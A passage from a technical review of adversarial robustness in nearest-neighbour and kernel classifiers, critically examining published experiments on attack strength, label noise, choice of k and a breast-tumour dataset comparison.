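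On Halfmoon and Abalone, the modified 1-NN beat all the alternatives at every attack radius. On MNIST, it was slightly less accurate than the others under weak direct and kernel-based attacks, but more accurate under strong ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the training set is large relative to the dimension, as their theory predicts.

Label noise could also explain this pattern. The classes overlap in Halfmoon and Abalone, but hardly at all in the MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Removing training points with conflicting labels helps more when such conflicts are common, whatever the density. Experiments that remove most of the Halfmoon points or add wrong labels to MNIST could separate the effect of label noise from that of density.

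How they tuned the method may also have contributed to the MNIST result. For each attack, they chose the cleaning-step radius that gave the best validation accuracy against the largest perturbation in the experiment. This can lower accuracy under weaker attacks, a problem plain 1-NN avoids because it has no radius to tune.

The experiments used a margin Δ of 0.45 and a δ of 0.1, so the cleaning step used about 157 neighbours per point on Halfmoon and MNIST and 136 on Abalone. A training point counted as reliable only if more than 95 per cent of these neighbours shared its label. On Abalone, 136 neighbours are 27 per cent of the training set, and animals with similar measurements often differ in age group, so few points can have passed. The method probably worked on Abalone mainly through its other rule, which keeps points with different labels more than r apart. The good result on Abalone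 is therefore weak evidence for the guarantee, which depends on reliable points. The Abalone test set also had only 100 animals, so an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

The direct attack always moves the input by exactly r, so it can overshoot. Suppose an input at 0.50 on a line has a mislabelled training point at 0.51. An attacker with r = 0.1 could succeed by moving the input to 0.51, but the direct attack moves it to 0.60, where the predicted label may be right again. This makes plain 1-NN especially look more robust than it is, because its errors lie in small regions around wrong labels. The modified version's true advantage on noisy data may therefore be larger than the plots show.

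Every classifier in these tests predicts with one neighbour. The tests do not show that a classifier with fixed k loses robustness as n grows, and they do not check the guarantee for growing k.

### Finding the smallest damaging change

Comparing values of k fairly requires finding the smallest change to each input that alters its predicted label. That change is much easier to compute for one neighbour than for several.

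Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute the robustness radius exactly for 1-NN. For each training point with a different label from the input, they find the smallest move that brings the input at least as close to that point as to every training point of the input's own class. Each of these conditions keeps the moved input on one side of the plane halfway between two training points, so each search is a convex problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time. The robustness radius is the length of the smallest move found across all the searches.

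They also correct an earlier claim that the best move is always straight towards a training point of another class. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the only training point in its class is at (10, -1), and the only one in the other class is at (10, 1.1). The line halfway between the two points is at height 0.05, so moving the input straight up by 0.05 is enough. Moving it straight towards the other class's point takes a distance of 0.46, about nine times as far. The error of a straight-line attack can be arbitrarily large.

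Many training points can constrain the best move. In a sample of 100 of these searches on MNIST, the solution lay on about 50 of the roughly 7,600 halfway planes in each search.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the space into regions within which the same k training points vote. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) searches for the closest region to an input that has a different prediction. There can be as many regions as there are ways to choose k of the n training points. For n = 2,000, that is up to 2,000 regions when k = 1, about 1.3 billion when k = 3, and about 2.7 × 10^14 when k = 5. Each region also has more boundaries to check as k grows, up to 1,999 for k = 1 and 9,975 for k = 5.

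An exact search is therefore practical only for k = 1. For larger k, Yang and colleagues find the closest training points whose labels differ from the one predicted for the input, and search only the regions that contain those points.

### Why an inexact attack can favour a larger k

The shortcut works well for k = 1 because every region then contains a training point. For larger k, there are usually far more regions than training points, so most regions contain none and the shortcut skips them.

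Suppose, for example, that training points with label 1 lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and points with label 0 lie at 5, 6 and 7. Both 1-NN and 3-NN change their prediction at 3.5, so the robustness radius of an input at 1 is 2.5 in both cases. For 1-NN, the shortcut examines the region around the point at 5, which begins at 3.5, and returns the correct radius. For 3-NN, the nearest neighbours between 3.5 and 4.5 are the points at 2, 5 and 6, so the prediction there is already 0. The shortcut skips this region because it contains no training point. The points at 5, 6 and 7 all lie in the next region, which begins at 4.5, so the shortcut returns a radius of 3.5. This makes 3-NN look 40 per cent more robust than 1-NN at this input, although the two are equally robust.

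Label noise causes a further problem for the attacker. With k = 1, the region around a differently labelled training point always has that point's label, but with a larger k, the neighbours may outvote a wrong label even at the point's own position. Examining that region then does not help the attacker.

Sitawarin and Wagner's attack moves the input gradually instead of searching regions. It first selects some nearby training points from the input's own class and some from another class. It then moves the input so that the other-class points come within the distance of the k-th neighbour and the own-class points fall outside it. An earlier version of the attack chose these points and the distance only at the start. The newer version updates both as the input moves and also tries several starting positions.

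They compared the attacks on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. They also attacked a 5-NN classifier on the full ten-digit dataset. The table gives the mean Euclidean length of the changes the attacks found, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data | k | Accuracy without attack | Region-based attack | Earlier gradient attack | Newer gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
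| 3 against 5 | 1 | not given | 2.475 (exact) | 3.434 | 2.748 |
| 3 against 5 | 3 | not given | 2.986 | 3.913 | 2.967 |
| 3 against 5 | 5 | not given | 3.247 | 3.976 | 3.091 |
| All ten digits | 5 | 96.7% | not tested | 3.319 | 2.187 |

On the two-digit data, the apparent benefit of a larger k depends on the attack. Raising k from 1 to 5 increases the mean change by 31 per cent under the region-based attack, but by only 13 per cent under the newer gradient attack. The region-based attack is better at k = 1, slightly worse at k = 3 and 5 per cent worse at k = 5, as expected if it misses more of the relevant regions as k grows. It also took about 44 hours at k = 5, compared with 5 minutes for the gradient attack.

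The value for k = 1 is exact, but the values for k = 5 are all upper bounds, so the smallest values in the table show that raising k from 1 to 5 increases the mean by at most 25 per cent. At k = 1, the newer gradient attack overestimates the exact value by 11 per cent. If it overestimates by the same percentage at k = 5, the true increase is about 13 per cent, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

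Part of the increase could also come from a change in accuracy, because the 200 test images include any that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and an attacker barely has to change those.

These experiments barely test the effect of label noise, because few of the images have wrong labels. In the theory for noise-free data, a larger k gives no extra protection once the training set is dense enough. But 2,000 images are very sparse in 784 dimensions, where a larger k may help because the attacker has to move the input close to several images of the other digit at once.

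The last row does not isolate the effect of sample size either. It uses the full training set of 60,000 images, but that set has ten classes instead of two, so an image of a 4 now has 9s nearby. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked only images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Any of these differences could help explain why the mean change fell from 3.091 to 2.187.

### Attack strength can reverse a comparison

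A weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as happened with the same 5-NN classifier. Under the earlier attack, it appeared more robust than an adversarially trained neural network, whose mean change was 2.826. Under the newer attack, it was clearly less robust than that network, though still more robust than an ordinary network, whose mean change was 1.397. The earlier attack also failed on 3 per cent of the images, while the newer one always succeeded.

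Sitawarin and Wagner found a similar reversal for a defence that takes a vote among 50 neighbours in a neural network's feature space. The mean change fell from 2.006 under the earlier attack to 1.261 under the newer one, so the defence went from looking more robust than the ordinary network to looking less robust.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that 1-NN had a lower error under attack than a convolutional neural network (a standard type of network for images) on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures). This agrees with the comparison to the ordinary network above.

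A lower bound on the robustness radius, which holds against every attack, would make comparisons across k more reliable. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive such bounds from the same halfway planes. Suppose an input is at distance a from a training point of its own class and at a larger distance b from a point of the other class, and the two points are c apart. The input's distance to the plane between them is then (b² - a²)/(2c). To make a given other-class point (the target) the nearest neighbour in 1-NN, an attacker must cross the planes between it and every own-class point, so the distance to the farthest of those planes is a lower bound for that target. The smallest of these bounds over all targets holds against every attack.

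The same reasoning works for larger k. With k = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs at least two points of the other class among the three nearest, so at most one can belong to the input's own class. For each target, the attacker can leave one plane uncrossed, so the second-farthest plane gives the bound. The attack needs two targets to succeed, so its overall bound is the second-smallest of these. In the example with six points on a line, this bound is 2.5, which equals the robustness radius, while the shortcut attack found 3.5.

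Wang, Liu and colleagues compute lower bounds in time that does not increase with k, and they describe the remaining gap to their attacks as reasonably small. A larger k is certain to be more robust only if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound for the smaller k. Comparing two attack results cannot establish this, because attacks give only upper bounds.

### More data with 20 per cent label noise

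Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri increased n on data with a known amount of label noise, but they used kernel classifiers instead of k-NN. In their simulation, 70 per cent of the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and belong to one class. The rest belong to the other class and lie on an off-centre circle of radius 0.2 inside the first. Points on the large circle are between 0.3 and 1.3 from the small one, so a single attack radius would not suit all of them. Each training and test label is wrong with probability 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 0.8.

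They measured astuteness on the adaptive regions from their theory, with kappa set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. To check a region, they evaluated the classifier on a grid with spacing of at most 0.01, then ruled out errors between grid points using a bound on how quickly its vote can change. This is more reliable than running an attack, but practical only in very few dimensions.

With an exponential kernel, whose weights fall exponentially with distance, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of kappa, though more slowly for larger regions. With a polynomial kernel, whose weights fall roughly with the square of the distance, accuracy approached its limit but astuteness did not, and astuteness was lower for larger regions.

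Each point on their curves comes from three trials of 20 test inputs. At an astuteness of 0.8, this gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish success from a large failure, but not to estimate a rate of convergence.

The two classifiers also differ in bandwidth, which at 10,000 training points is 0.033 for the exponential kernel and 0.0046 for the polynomial one. For a query on the large circle, nearby training points have a combined weight equal to about 73 full votes with the exponential kernel and 16 with the polynomial one. The earlier rule of thumb gives about 41 neighbours for this sample size and noise level, so the polynomial kernel may fail partly because it averages too few labels.

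In the gap between the circles, however, the way its weights fall with distance gives the larger class an advantage that does not disappear with more data, as in the earlier example with weights of one over the distance. Once the distance to the training points is much larger than the bandwidth, each weight is nearly the squared bandwidth divided by the squared distance. The bandwidth then cancels out of the vote, so shrinking it no longer moves the boundary.

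The exponential kernel worked at sample sizes far too small for its theoretical guarantee to be informative. The theorem requires (n/log n) × K(x/h) to grow without limit as n grows, at every distance x, where K is the kernel's weight function. With the bandwidth used here, this quantity does not exceed 1 at x = 1 until n reaches about 10^47.

The simulation is indirect evidence about k-NN. It supports the idea that averaging enough nearby labels protects against noise throughout a region, but it does not show how many neighbours are enough. It also does not separate the results by density, although the small circle has about twice as many training points per unit of length as the large one.

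### Choosing the neighbourhood under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a wider neighbourhood helps against attacks, using the local polynomial method from their theory. In one simulation, they generated 400 training points on a line, with eta close to 1/2 in a wide region around the boundary. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong about 42 per cent of the time on these data. They chose the bandwidth once by ordinary validation error and once by validation error under attack, at attack radii up to 0.08.

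When the bandwidth was chosen for ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs near a change of label rose sharply with the attack radius. The advantage of choosing it by error under attack grew with the radius, while the loss in ordinary accuracy stayed modest. This supports the advice to select k by error under attack, although the experiment did not include k-NN.

Another simulation tested the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness with 3,000 points on a line. Eta falls below 1/2 in two pockets, each about 0.10 wide. Predicting the surrounding label throughout a pocket lowers ordinary accuracy by about 0.016 for the shallower pocket and 0.032 for the deeper one. Keeping either pocket lets an attacker change the predictions for inputs near its two edges. At r = 0.02, these are 8 per cent of all inputs, which adds at least 0.04 to the error under attack. Erasing both pockets therefore reduces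 the error under attack even at this small radius.

Zhang and colleagues limited the permitted loss of ordinary accuracy and picked the best of their fitted classifiers within that limit. As they relaxed the limit from 0.02 to 0.10, the excess error under attack stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off, as their tradeoff theorem predicts. They used the true distribution to pick the classifiers, so the result shows what was possible with their method and may not be achievable from the data alone.

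They then compared the method with pruned k-NN, the modified 1-NN and two kinds of adversarially trained neural networks. The simulated inputs fill a square in which the correct prediction changes three times from left to right, and about 21 per cent of labels differ from it. With 200, 400 and 600 training points, the local polynomial method had the lowest error under attack at small and moderate radii. At larger radii, the methods' errors were closer together.

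This comparison varies n on noisy data, but only by a factor of three, which reduces the typical spacing between points by a factor of about 1.7. The nearest-neighbour methods also clean their training data first, so the comparison doesn't show how a plain vote with fixed or growing k would perform.

### The breast-cancer comparison

Zhang and colleagues also compared the five methods on real data from 569 breast tumours, of which 357 were benign and 212 malignant. The methods classified each tumour as benign or malignant using three measurements of its cell nuclei: mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness. They split the data at random into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and repeated this 100 times. They trained every method for an attack radius of 0.08 and tested it at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08.

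| Method | Mean error over all radii | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial method | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| Adversarially trained network (PGD-AT) | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| Adversarially trained network (TRADES) | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Pruned k-NN | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Modified 1-NN | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher error rates than the other three methods at every radius, including in the test without an attack. With about 114 test cases per split, pruned k-NN made around 10 errors and the local polynomial method around 7. The standard errors were calculated as if the 100 splits were independent samples, but every split reuses the same 569 cases, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about how the methods would compare on new patients.

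The results fit the theoretical argument for averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood, but they do not isolate its effect. The description of the experiment does not give k for the pruned classifier. Pruning for a radius of 0.08 also requires training points with different labels to be at least 0.16 apart. If 455 points were spread evenly over a cube of side 1, their typical spacing would be about 0.13, so pruning can remove many useful points near the boundary. The modified 1-NN requires a separation of only 0.08 but did slightly worse, so pruning distance alone does not explain the ranking.

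How the data were prepared also limits what the test can show about density. Zhang and colleagues replaced each measurement with its rank among the training cases, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This spreads each feature almost evenly, even if the original measurements cluster, although combinations of features can still be unevenly distributed. An attack of size 0.08 can move one feature past about 8 per cent of the training cases. In the original units, this is a small change where cases are common and a large one where they are rare. In effect, the attack radius adapts to the density of each feature, whereas most of the theory uses a fixed radius and lets the density vary.
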